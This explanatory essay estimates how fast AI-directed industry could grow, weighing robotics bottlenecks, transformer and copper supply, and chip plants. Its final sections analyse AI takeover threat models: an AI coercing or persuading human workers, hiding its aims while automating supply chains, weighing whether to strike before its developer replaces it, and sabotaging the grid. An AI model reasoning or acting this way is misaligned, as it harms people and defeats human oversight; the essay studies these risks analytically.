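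Redesign helps most in a fast-growing industry. After the amount of equipment had doubled three times, at least seven-eighths of it would be new, and engineers could have designed all the new equipment for robots. But the first doubling would depend on the factories, power lines and mines that exist now. Their owners could replace equipment early instead of repairing it, though only as fast as new equipment became available.

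Small markets are another obstacle. An automated laboratory centrifuge costs $80,000 and an ordinary one $2,000, although the head of the robotics company Medra told the magazine Nautilus that the difference is "really just software". Too few laboratories buy the automated version to justify large production runs. Medra instead uses general-purpose robots to operate ordinary instruments, which makes sense at these prices but again requires a robot that can cope with equipment designed for people.

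Prefabrication moves work into a factory, but a robot still has to bring the replacement part to the installed module, even when that module is at the top of a telephone pole.

### The steps most likely to be last

The ranking below depends mostly on whether industry can avoid a step, because industry doesn't need a capable robot for a step it can design out of a process. The order is a judgement, and a good robot hand with a working sense of touch could quickly change which steps rank highest.

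1. Repairing old equipment by feel in confined spaces. Numbed fingers show how much people rely on touch for fine work, and Binder expects automation to lag longest here. By February 2026 no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a PC case, which is a far more standard space than the inside of an ageing power plant. Redesign comes too late for equipment that already exists.

2. Installing and repairing things in unfamiliar, scattered places, such as crawl spaces and renovated buildings. Robots have rarely shown that they can transfer a skill to a new setting, and even furniture assembly is at an early research stage. Each site also needs its own robot or a way to get one there. Much of this work is at least visible, which makes it somewhat easier than repair by feel.

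3. Laying out wiring harnesses and similar floppy parts. No machine does the whole job, despite decades of automation in the factories around it. However, the work takes place indoors, and engineers can simplify the harness or divide it into modules.

4. Joining pipes, tying reinforcing bars and aligning steel on building sites. Existing robots handle only single steps, and Binder's general construction machine is still a sketch. Driverless mining trucks show that rough ground is not an obstacle in itself, and the parts are large enough to tolerate crude hands.

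5. Assembling varied products in factories. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on a set of difficult household tasks, several of which needed similar precision, as Rivière and Denain report. But robots already insert some connectors reliably, and a factory can arrange its parts, lighting and tools to suit them.

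## How fast machines and people could build more machines

AI can speed up industry long before machines can do skilled manual work such as repairing an old power plant by feel, because people can do that work while AI does the planning. At first, growth depends on how much more people can produce with AI's help. Once machines can do the manual work, growth depends on how quickly factories, mines and power plants can supply what is needed to build more of them.

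### People working under AI direction

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, call the first stage AI-directed human labour. Workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. AI would follow what each person did, advise them in real time, and adjust the plans for the whole site as work progressed. This requires no robots, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough at cognitive work. They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold, and a forum version of the paper suggests that this could happen within a few years. To reach the estimate, they multiply factors of 2 for better workers, 3 for better organisation and 2 for a larger manual workforce, then round the product down from 12.

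The factor for better workers comes mainly from studies of mostly manual jobs, in which a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. Only about one worker in 700 is that good, and AI would have to bring nearly everyone up to that level to get the full factor. Raising the average worker by one standard deviation would add 20% to 30% to output. AI coaching could plausibly do this, since it can tell people what to do next and catch mistakes early, but it cannot give them strength or the manual skill that comes with practice.

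To estimate the gains from better organisation, Davidson and Hadshar compare average firms with firms two standard deviations above the mean, which are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Much of that gap may have little to do with management. According to the third part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the top tenth of US plants get at least 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. But the factors that AI could plausibly replace (management, research, software and workers' education) explain only about a third of the spread between plants. The rest comes from factors such as location, pricing and errors in the data. Closing that third of the gap would raise output by about 12%, far short of a factor of 3. Binder's figure leaves out the possibility that AI might run a factory better than anyone does today.

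A single industry could realistically double its manual workforce by hiring from offices, shops and restaurants, but doubling it across a whole economy would be harder. If about 34% of US work can be done from home, as GPT-4o estimated, and everyone doing that work moved to on-site jobs, the on-site workforce would grow by about half. The new workers would also need training. AI guidance might shorten an electrician's apprenticeship, but a beginner following it could still leave a hidden fault in a wall.

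All these workers also need machines. If machines account for a third of costs and the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 0.5, quadrupling effective labour only doubles output while the stock of machines stays the same.

| | Davidson and Hadshar | More cautious figures |
|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2 | 1.25 |
| Better organisation | 3 | 1.12 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 |
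| All three together | 12 | 2.1 |
| All three, with no extra machines | 6 | 1.6 |

The last row is a little too pessimistic, because extra workers could run the existing machines at night. Still, the evidence supports a doubling much better than a tenfold increase. Even a doubling would be remarkable, since it takes 35 years at the usual US growth rate of 2%. It would happen only once, and further growth would need more machines.

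### How long a factory takes to produce its own value

The robot doubling time is how long a stock of robots, and the industry behind it, takes to double. A rough estimate needs only the value of the machines and the value of what they produce in a year. If a $1 billion factory produces $1 billion of new equipment a year, it can pay for a copy of itself in one year. If it produces half as much, it needs two. When the owners reinvest everything as they go along, and some machines wear out,

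growth rate = yearly output / capital − share of capital that wears out each year

doubling time = 0.69 / growth rate

Davidson and Hadshar apply the simple ratio to US manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, and get a doubling time of about two years. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, the formulas give a growth rate of 0.38 and a doubling time of 1.8 years, so the refinement changes little. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to cut the time by a factor of two to four, and conclude that the number of robots could double in about a year or less. That adjustment depends on the same generous view of how much AI could improve management as the tenfold estimate.

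Davidson and Hadshar also calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months if it cost $100,000. But that price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, because an owner who expects to use a factory for ten years charges a tenth of its cost to each year's robots. If the number of robots has to double every year, new factories must pay for themselves in about one year, and that part of the price rises tenfold. After allowing for this and for cheaper labour, they again arrive at about a year. They call the work a rough research note, and at one point widen the estimate to "a few years".

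The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. That pace reflects limited demand for robots that could do only narrow jobs, rather than how fast industry could have built them. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. However, each of these industries was small enough to draw machines, materials and workers from the rest of the economy, while an industry that makes up most of the economy has to supply its own.

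### Counting the whole supply chain

Binder's input–output tables include the mines, steelworks and power plants behind each factory. For an economy with a single product, his method reduces to

1 = a + d + g·b

Each dollar of output uses up *a* dollars of materials and energy and *d* dollars of replacements for worn-out equipment. Each dollar of yearly output requires *b* dollars of capital, so growth at rate *g* takes another *g·b* dollars. If *a* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, 0.4 dollars are left for growth. If *b* is 0.8, *g* is then 0.4/0.8, or 0.5 a year, and the economy doubles in 1.4 years.

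In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves this for 398 industries at once and finds the mix that grows fastest. He assumes that machines can do every task, that they use 2017 production methods, and that technology stops improving. A $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four people, and a server with eight AI chips does the thinking of about 130 people. In the table below, each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

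| Assumption added | Doubling time at today's operating hours | With round-the-clock staffing | With no downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and chips cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New buildings take six months and equipment one month | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume roughly half the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

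Consumption makes the largest difference. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest heavily because those that don't would fall behind. In his example, two countries start out equal and could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years.

The cost of robots and computing matters more than Binder suggested in August 2026. He wrote that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth, but in his own results it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's operating hours. The cost estimate could be off by a factor of ten, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

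The choice of country matters less. With coarser data for 18 rich countries, and assuming free labour, the doubling time ranges from about one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany. This range excludes Ireland and Britain, whose figures are unreliable.

None of these figures applies to the first years of growth, because today's economy doesn't produce the mix of goods that would let it grow fastest. Machinery is 1.1% of US output but 17% of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix. He therefore expects the first doubling of electricity generation after full automation to take about four years, and the second about two.

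The calculation makes a strong case that the supply chain could support rapid growth if machines did all the work. Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production would greatly raise growth, even without automated research. But the calculation gives no reason to think that machines will do all the work. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder objected that the results show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

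### The fastest growth so far

No large economy has come close to doubling its industry in a year. South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13.2% a year at its peak, and China's electricity production by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007, according to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a forum post by an engineer. At those rates, doubling takes between five and six years.

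Binder's first doubling of electricity takes four years, or 19% growth a year, which is only about a third faster than China managed. The second takes two years, or 41% growth a year, nearly three times China's rate.

A sceptic could argue that these records reflect limits other than labour, since both countries had many workers leaving farms for factories and could buy machines abroad, yet neither got beyond 15%. The best reply is that people in both countries consumed much of what they produced instead of investing it. Suppose an economy's capital is worth two years of output, it invests 35% of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. Its capital then grows by 12.5% a year, close to South Korea's record. If it invested all its output, its capital would grow by 45% a year.

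Investment alone could therefore explain much of the difference between the records and Binder's forecast. But no country has invested anywhere near all its output, so nobody knows what would run short first if one did.

### Waiting for a transformer

Every power plant, large factory and data centre needs transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. In 2024, buyers in the United States had to wait two to four years for a large one, compared with months in 2020, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) by NIAC, the council that advises the US government on infrastructure. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* put the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid.

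More recent figures for lead times vary by transformer type and market. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 months for the largest, while pv magazine USA (2026) reported in May that some high-capacity units took up to four years.

Demand for the units that connect power plants rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, or about 25% a year. If that growth was enough to create waits of nearly three years, an industry trying to double every year would hit the same shortage almost at once.

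Binder leaves these waits out of his model because most of the time is spent in a queue. Actually making a large transformer takes about three months. Suppose labour is free, and a company's robots can put up a factory and its power plant in six months, but the transformer takes 143 weeks. The only transformer factory makes 100 a year and has 250 earlier orders to fill. If more such factories were already open and shared the orders, the wait would shrink:

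| Transformer factories | Weeks in the queue | Weeks to make | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 13 | 143 |
| 2 | 65 | 13 | 78 |
| 4 | 33 | 13 | 46 |
| 10 | 13 | 13 | 26 |

Money can therefore remove most of the wait, but not immediately. If a transformer factory takes 18 months to build, the company will wait at least 21 months for a transformer from a new factory, whatever it pays. It could outbid another buyer for an existing order, but then that buyer would wait instead. Free labour from robots helps once they can build transformer factories faster, but those factories will also need special steel.

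Recent experience partly supports Binder. The wait for the smaller transformers that serve neighbourhoods fell from over 100 weeks in 2023 to 30 weeks in mid-2025, according to EEPower's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*. Power Magazine reports that manufacturers have also announced nearly $1.8 billion of new factories in North America. But the waits for large units stayed above 100 weeks throughout that period, and Wood Mackenzie expected the shortage of one type of transformer that data centres use to get worse. So investment does shorten the waits, but it takes several years.

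### Copper mines

Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, in buildings, cables and machines. Binder estimates the total at 800 million tonnes, and mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year. Doubling the world's stock of capital with today's methods would therefore take about 35 years of mining at the current rate. Doubling it in one year would require 35 times the current mine output.

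Binder mainly asks what this would cost. Copper ore now contains about 0.5% copper. Once the economy had doubled, miners would be working ore with about 0.37% copper, and each tonne of copper would need about a third more mining equipment. If the economy grew to ten times its present size, each tonne would need about 3.3 times as much equipment as now. Since all mining is only about 1% of output, the economy could afford the extra equipment. Builders could also switch to aluminium, which is far more plentiful. An aluminium cable has to be thicker to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

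The cost of a mine is a poor guide to how long it takes to open. Suppose a new mine takes five years and the rest of the economy doubles every year. By the time the mine opens, demand for copper is 32 times what it was when work began, so mining companies have to plan for that increase from the start. If they spend evenly over the five years, their money is tied up for two and a half years on average. Investment elsewhere would have grown 5.7-fold in that time, so mines in effect cost 5.7 times as much. An economy that spends 1% of its output on mining can afford that.

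In this calculation, however, no new copper mines open for the first five years, so builders must rely on existing mines, scrap and aluminium. A long delay in a small industry mostly postpones rapid growth and does much less to slow it once it begins, provided that someone starts the mines early enough.

Oil is a harder case, because cheap reserves would run out after roughly a fourfold expansion. With round-the-clock staffing, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries would lengthen Binder's doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5, and replacing them with nuclear power would lengthen it to 1.4. The solar figure is optimistic because it includes only four hours of storage, which Binder agreed was too little after a reader objected.

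### Chip plants

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by a Samsung engineer, gives the most detailed objection about equipment. A plant for advanced chips costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and they take seven to nine months to assemble and install. After that, engineers at the most advanced plants typically spend one or two years reducing the share of faulty chips. This work is slow because a change at step 50 may cause a fault at step 350, nobody can simulate all these interactions, and a single batch can take months to pass through the plant.

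The engineer guesses that capacity to make advanced chips would grow by only about 17% to 18% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14%, if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and good humanoid robots existed. Robots would add little to this growth because the plants already run automatically, apart from maintenance and repair.

Readers raised the same problem in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, and that industry can compensate for slow construction by starting more plants at once. By his figures, about 6 million AI chips could do the thinking of 100 million workers. One reader was not convinced that any amount of money could expand such a complicated industry so quickly.

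Money seems to be available. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that chip plants cost little compared with what buyers already pay for AI hardware. But Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* identifies chip production as probably the slowest of the loops through which AI could improve itself. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in an AI project's computing power adds roughly a year to the time it takes.

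The engineer and Binder can both be right, because they forecast different periods. Two or three years is barely long enough to build one plant, so growth over that time depends mostly on plants already under construction. Binder describes an industry that has had years to expand. His case is weaker if AI needs 100 times as much computing power per worker as he assumes, because 600 million chips would no longer be a small part of the economy.

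### How much a delay costs

Delays hurt a fast-growing economy more than a slow one. If all new equipment takes T years to start working, the machines that start today came from the output of T years ago, when the economy was smaller. Binder shows that the growth rate g then satisfies

g = r · e^(−g·T)

where r is the growth rate without any delay. The table below uses an r of 0.8, close to his estimate for round-the-clock staffing, and then doubles it to see what much better machines would add.

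| Delay for all equipment | Doubling time | Doubling time if machines produce twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years | 0.4 years |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 years | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 years | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 4.3 | 3.4 |

Doubling what machines produce halves the doubling time if there is no delay, but shortens it by only a quarter if there is a five-year delay. Intelligence therefore helps an economy that builds slowly mainly if it shortens the delays. Even with a ten-year delay on everything, an economy that reinvested all its output would eventually grow faster than South Korea did at its fastest.

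Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Binder thinks robots working around the clock could cut the typical time to three to six months. Chemistry would still limit how fast some processes can go. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and an advanced chip takes about 90 days to make. These waits make it very hard to double industry every few weeks with today's methods, but they don't rule out doubling it every year.

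The economy in Binder's forecast only copies existing designs, so experiments limit its growth less than they would if it also needed new ones. Experiments are still needed before the growth starts, to develop robots that can do the work, and again whenever engineers want a better design. Chip plants are a partial exception, because even a copy of a working plant may need many test batches.

Money and intelligence can't shorten a permit procedure unless the government agrees to change it. In his later estimates, Binder assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory delay, which is the least realistic of his assumptions about time. If permits delayed all new equipment by five years, the doubling time in the table would rise from 0.9 years to 2.9. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder expects competition between countries to undermine strict rules. If production doubled every year, a country with a two-year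 head start would produce four times as much as its rivals. But power lines and copper mines are much harder to move abroad than robot factories.

### How much faster it could become

A doubling time of about a year would probably shrink, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the cost of making them halves, which would also double their growth rate. They take three doublings as typical of the economy as a whole. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take half a year each, and the three after that a quarter. If this pattern continued, all the doublings together would take no more than six years, so growth would in theory become infinitely fast within that time. In practice, growth would stop accelerating when the doubling time fell to the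 time needed to build a factory or cure concrete, or when some essential type of equipment failed to get cheaper.

Binder argues that growth could be faster even without new inventions. Factories without people need no offices or canteens, and older production methods that used more labour and less machinery become attractive again when labour is cheap. He estimates that such changes could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

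Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the ultimate limit on doubling speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they suggest that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that animals prove physical things can double very fast, but calls this weak evidence about what AI could build. Rats get their building materials ready-made from food, whereas a robot factory needs refined metals, chips and electricity.

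Energy sets a firmer limit. In part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder points out that an economy running on solar panels cannot grow faster than the panels can generate the energy used to make them. Today's panels take about a year to do that, which rules out doubling in much less than eight months. He has also designed a minimal solar power system that could double in weeks, according to Epoch AI, but the design assumes abundant robot labour, and nobody has built it.

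## Whether an AI takeover would need every step

An AI that meant to take over would not need industry to double every year. It might not even need robots, because people could go on doing the physical work under its control. How many physical tasks machines must master depends on what happens to people afterwards:

| Outcome | Who does the physical work afterwards | Tasks machines must be able to do |
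|---|---|---|
| AI controls people, who keep working | People and machines | Only those that people refuse to do |
| AI carries on without people | Machines | Every task that keeps its chips and power running |
| People die out, and the AI means to last | Machines, once too few people are left to work | Every task that keeps its chips and power running |

An AI that killed everyone and meant to last would have to be able to carry on without people, but having that ability would not mean it had to kill them.

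### Carrying on without people

Cotra (2026) defines this ability in *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support it, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died.

The definition covers what companies have built as well as what AI can do. If AI could run every power plant through robots but people still ran them, and those people suddenly died, the AI might lose electricity before it had enough robots. Cotra doubts that, once AI has such abilities, regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay their use in the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

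"Every task" here means every task in the smallest industry that can sustain the AI, which excludes restaurants and schools, as Binder's self-copying economy does. An AI that only wanted to survive could also do without most new construction, although Cotra's definition requires growth. Such an AI would still need repairs, which include some of the work machines do worst.

In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, with a median of fifty years, and thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. They are closer on software. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubts that it would have the bodies it needs.

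The number of robots may not be the main obstacle. Manufacturers could ship roughly 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If annual shipments doubled every year, the total shipped would pass 10 million in 2033 and 100 million in 2036, about when Cotra's ten years end. Lee accepts that manufacturing growth is predictable once it has started, but he doesn't think today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start of such a trend.

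Lee also thinks AI might lack the practical knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable, and that a very capable AI could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

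Trial and error would be slow in a chip plant. Training in advance is the more convincing answer, but it works best where automation is profitable. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that companies have less reason to automate the many small suppliers further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work, so her forecast depends heavily on such robots arriving soon.

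Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people it would take to keep AI running. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions today. She finds it plausible that millions of robots and only thousands of people working under AI direction could one day sustain a large AI population. Lee thinks it would still take tens of millions of people, because the remaining work is so widely scattered.

The number of people an AI would need matters a great deal for a takeover. If a few thousand were enough, it could get by with a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors, but if it needed tens of millions, it would have to govern a population the size of a country's. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes.

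### Killing the workforce too early

In 2022 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, replies that if this happened in a world like today's, the AI would probably lose too, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built.

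If Lee is right about the semiconductor industry, the existing chips could wear out long before the AI learned to make more. The AI would have more time if it could run on a tenth of them and keep the rest as spares. A reader of Heninger's post complained more generally that Heninger had missed partial solutions because he had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's side. Spare chips would still need electricity, though, and a power grid without staff would probably fail years before the chips did.

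A cautious AI would first test whether it could run the whole supply chain. Heninger thinks this would give it away, because it is much easier to see that an AI is making semiconductors than that it is lying about its goals. But people would also have to find the activity suspicious. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own operations. Nobody would then have a reason to suspect an AI that was practising the skills it needs to run the supply chain, because the companies would have asked it to do that work.

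In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer writes about a project he led at the research organisation RAND. His team set out to show that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered three kinds of global catastrophe and concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, because people are so numerous, adaptable and spread out, but they could not rule it out.

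The team found that an AI would need four things:

1. the goal of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that could cause it
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to keep operating without people

They concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four was missing.

RAND includes the last requirement for a different reason than Heninger does. Some people would still be alive after a collapse, so the AI would have to keep acting without people to maintain it. By then, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the infrastructure that AI depends on today "would almost certainly shut down". Even an AI with no interest in its own future would have this problem, although it would need to last only for a limited time.

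The analysis is a weaker guide to what a very capable AI might do. RAND considered only three known kinds of catastrophe, and asked whether an AI could kill everyone while people still ran the world. An AI that already had control could take its time and have people build the robots it needed first. Bottleneck tasks would then delay extinction but not prevent it.

### An AI that gambles or does not mind dying

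Heninger's argument applies to an AI that is competent, has long-term goals and must survive to achieve them. He doubts that every powerful AI would have long-term goals. An AI without such goals might not care whether it destroyed itself, but it would also have less reason to seize resources. He compares the remaining danger to murder-suicide, which is rarer than killing for gain but does happen.

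An AI could also overestimate its abilities. Suppose it needs 100 skills that it has never tested, and it is 99% sure that it has each one. If the doubts are independent, it should be only 37% sure that it has all of them, by the same multiplication as in the O-ring model. A competent AI would do this calculation and wait, but an overconfident one might attempt a takeover anyway, which would kill people even if the AI could not survive without them.

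Whether an AI would do better to wait also depends on how likely people are to stop it in the meantime. Suppose it would have a 10% chance of surviving if it killed everyone now, and a 90% chance if it waited until machines could do every task. If people have a 50% chance of discovering and stopping it before then, waiting still gives it a 45% chance of surviving. Acting now is the better choice only if the chance of being stopped is above about 89%. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within months might think the chance was that high.

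In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI would have a reason to kill people besides wanting their resources, because people who have built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first. This is a good reason for an AI to want control over computer chips and laboratories, but a weaker reason to kill everyone early, because an AI with that control could stop rival projects while people kept its power plants running.

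The AI's goal of surviving may not matter if a person is directing it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts: people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. A person who wants to kill as many others as possible may not care who runs the power plants afterwards. RAND's four requirements would still make it very hard for such a person to cause extinction, but a catastrophe that killed many millions would require much less.

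Heninger therefore gives a good reason to expect a capable, far-sighted AI to keep people alive until it no longer needs them, but much less reason to feel safe if the AI, or someone controlling it, is reckless or desperate.

### Getting people to do the missing steps

An AI that kept people working would avoid most of these problems. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI connected to the internet can obtain money and use it to hire people, so at first it does not need to do physical work itself.

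Heninger objects that the AI would need cooperation from all the relevant workers, who live all over the world and disagree about politics. This would be a serious difficulty if the workers had to share the AI's aims, but an electrician can wire a data centre without approving of what its computers will do. Most work would carry on as long as workers were paid and their orders looked normal, and the AI would mainly need to win over or deceive the people who could notice what was happening and stop it.

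AI is already persuasive in some settings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader. On questions of British policy, elite debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

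The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

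These results are weak evidence that an AI could recruit a workforce. Giving away 21 pence is a much smaller act than hiding a crime or obeying an AI against one's own government, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An AI that needed people to keep working for years would have to keep persuading them, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

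Averages are also a poor guide to how many unusual people an AI could find. If one person in 10,000 were willing to do something serious for an AI, it would find about 100 of them in a million conversations, but the experiments did not measure that rate. The results may matter more for the few officials and auditors who decide how much power an AI gets. Hackenburg and colleagues mention AI auditors as possible targets, although auditors may be harder to fool than survey volunteers.

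Coercion has a longer record than AI persuasion. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of about 9 million people, surrendered to Germany after five days of fighting and the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed roughly a thousand people. The Dutch civil service kept running the country under German supervision. Railway workers operated the trains for more than four years, including those that deported Dutch Jews. An occupier can evidently get essential work out of a country's workers without replacing or persuading them.

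The same railway also shows how workers can use a bottleneck. In September 1944, with Allied armies close by, the Dutch government in exile called a rail strike, and about 30,000 workers stayed off the job until the war ended. The Germans brought in their own railway staff to run the trains they needed most. An AI without capable robots would have no such replacements. It would also need people to enforce its threats, since guarding and policing are physical work too. Lee hopes that people would refuse to live under an AI's detailed instructions, but the Dutch strike began only when many people expected the occupation to end soon.

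People who still did the essential work could in principle end an AI's control by all stopping at once. Doing so would seriously harm them too, because the grid that powers the AI also powers hospitals and water pumps. They would also have to coordinate without the AI noticing, perhaps over networks that it monitored. Human bottlenecks give people some power over an AI, but whether they could use it depends much more on politics and communication than on how well robots can do repairs. That power would also shrink as machines took over more of the work.

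### Machinery smaller than robots

Cotra thinks something other than robots could replace human hands. She can imagine very capable AI directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological, self-replicating machines, and she finds it hard to argue that the chance of this is very low. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find a replacement eventually, but thinks it might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody is close to building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

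Bacteria prove that something very small can copy itself within hours from common materials. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could design microscopic machines to do the work of an industrial economy. Besides copying themselves, the machines would have to produce electricity and either make computer chips or replace them with something else. The research to design them would have to start in laboratories that people or robots operate, with the usual delays from slow experiments.

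It is also unclear whether an AI would need such machines. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* treats them as central to Yudkowsky's account of the danger, but suggests that an AI could instead take over one country and build up its robots there before attacking everyone else. This route would still face the usual bottlenecks. No country makes the most advanced chips entirely by itself, so the AI would have to keep trading with the rest of the world or rebuild the missing industries at home.

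The evidence on robot hands and factories is not enough to determine how likely the microscopic route is to work. If that route has even a 10% chance of working soon, slow progress in robotics is not a reliable sign that an AI still depends on people.

### Breaking one link

Causing harm is easier than replacing the workforce because an attacker may need to break only one of the links that production depends on. Jones therefore expects weak links to delay AI's benefits but not its harms. Harm could also come sooner because many attacks need only a computer. In a podcast from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he says that an AI able to do everything the best software engineer can do on a computer is either here now or will easily arrive within five years, and he names hacking the electric grid as one danger. Such an AI could arrive well before robots that can wire a building.

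The advantage can be large in the O-ring model. If production depends on twenty links and an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each one, at least one fails 64% of the time. Giving every link a backup that must be attacked separately lowers this to 5%, but backups with the same flaw as the original don't lower it. Having many links is therefore dangerous mainly when nothing independent can replace a broken one. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* discusses whether a certain type of complexity makes societies so fragile that it poses a catastrophic or even existential risk.

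Defenders also adapt after an attack, as German firms did when bombers hit their ball-bearing plants. But Speer thought rapid, repeated raids would have worked, and an AI could repeat its attacks much faster than an air force could. Defenders will have AI too, and can use it to find and fix flaws before an attacker exploits them. Software fixes can spread worldwide in hours, but physical repairs take longer and depend on the same electricians and equipment makers that already limit construction.

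Sabotage is also less useful to an AI that wants to stay in power than to a person who only wants to do damage. The AI runs on the grid and buys its chips through the financial system, so until it is self-sufficient, breaking either could harm the AI as much as its opponents. It might gain more from threatening an attack than from carrying one out. Jones's asymmetry applies most strongly to human misuse, and it gives more reason to fear sudden damage than lasting AI control.

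There is still time to prepare in the years before machines can do everything. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a country's AI strategy. Jones considers it easy to justify spending a third of 1% of US GDP, about $100 billion, on AI safety. It would be sensible to spend some of that money on spare equipment and independent backups, since they would also help after a storm or an ordinary breakdown.
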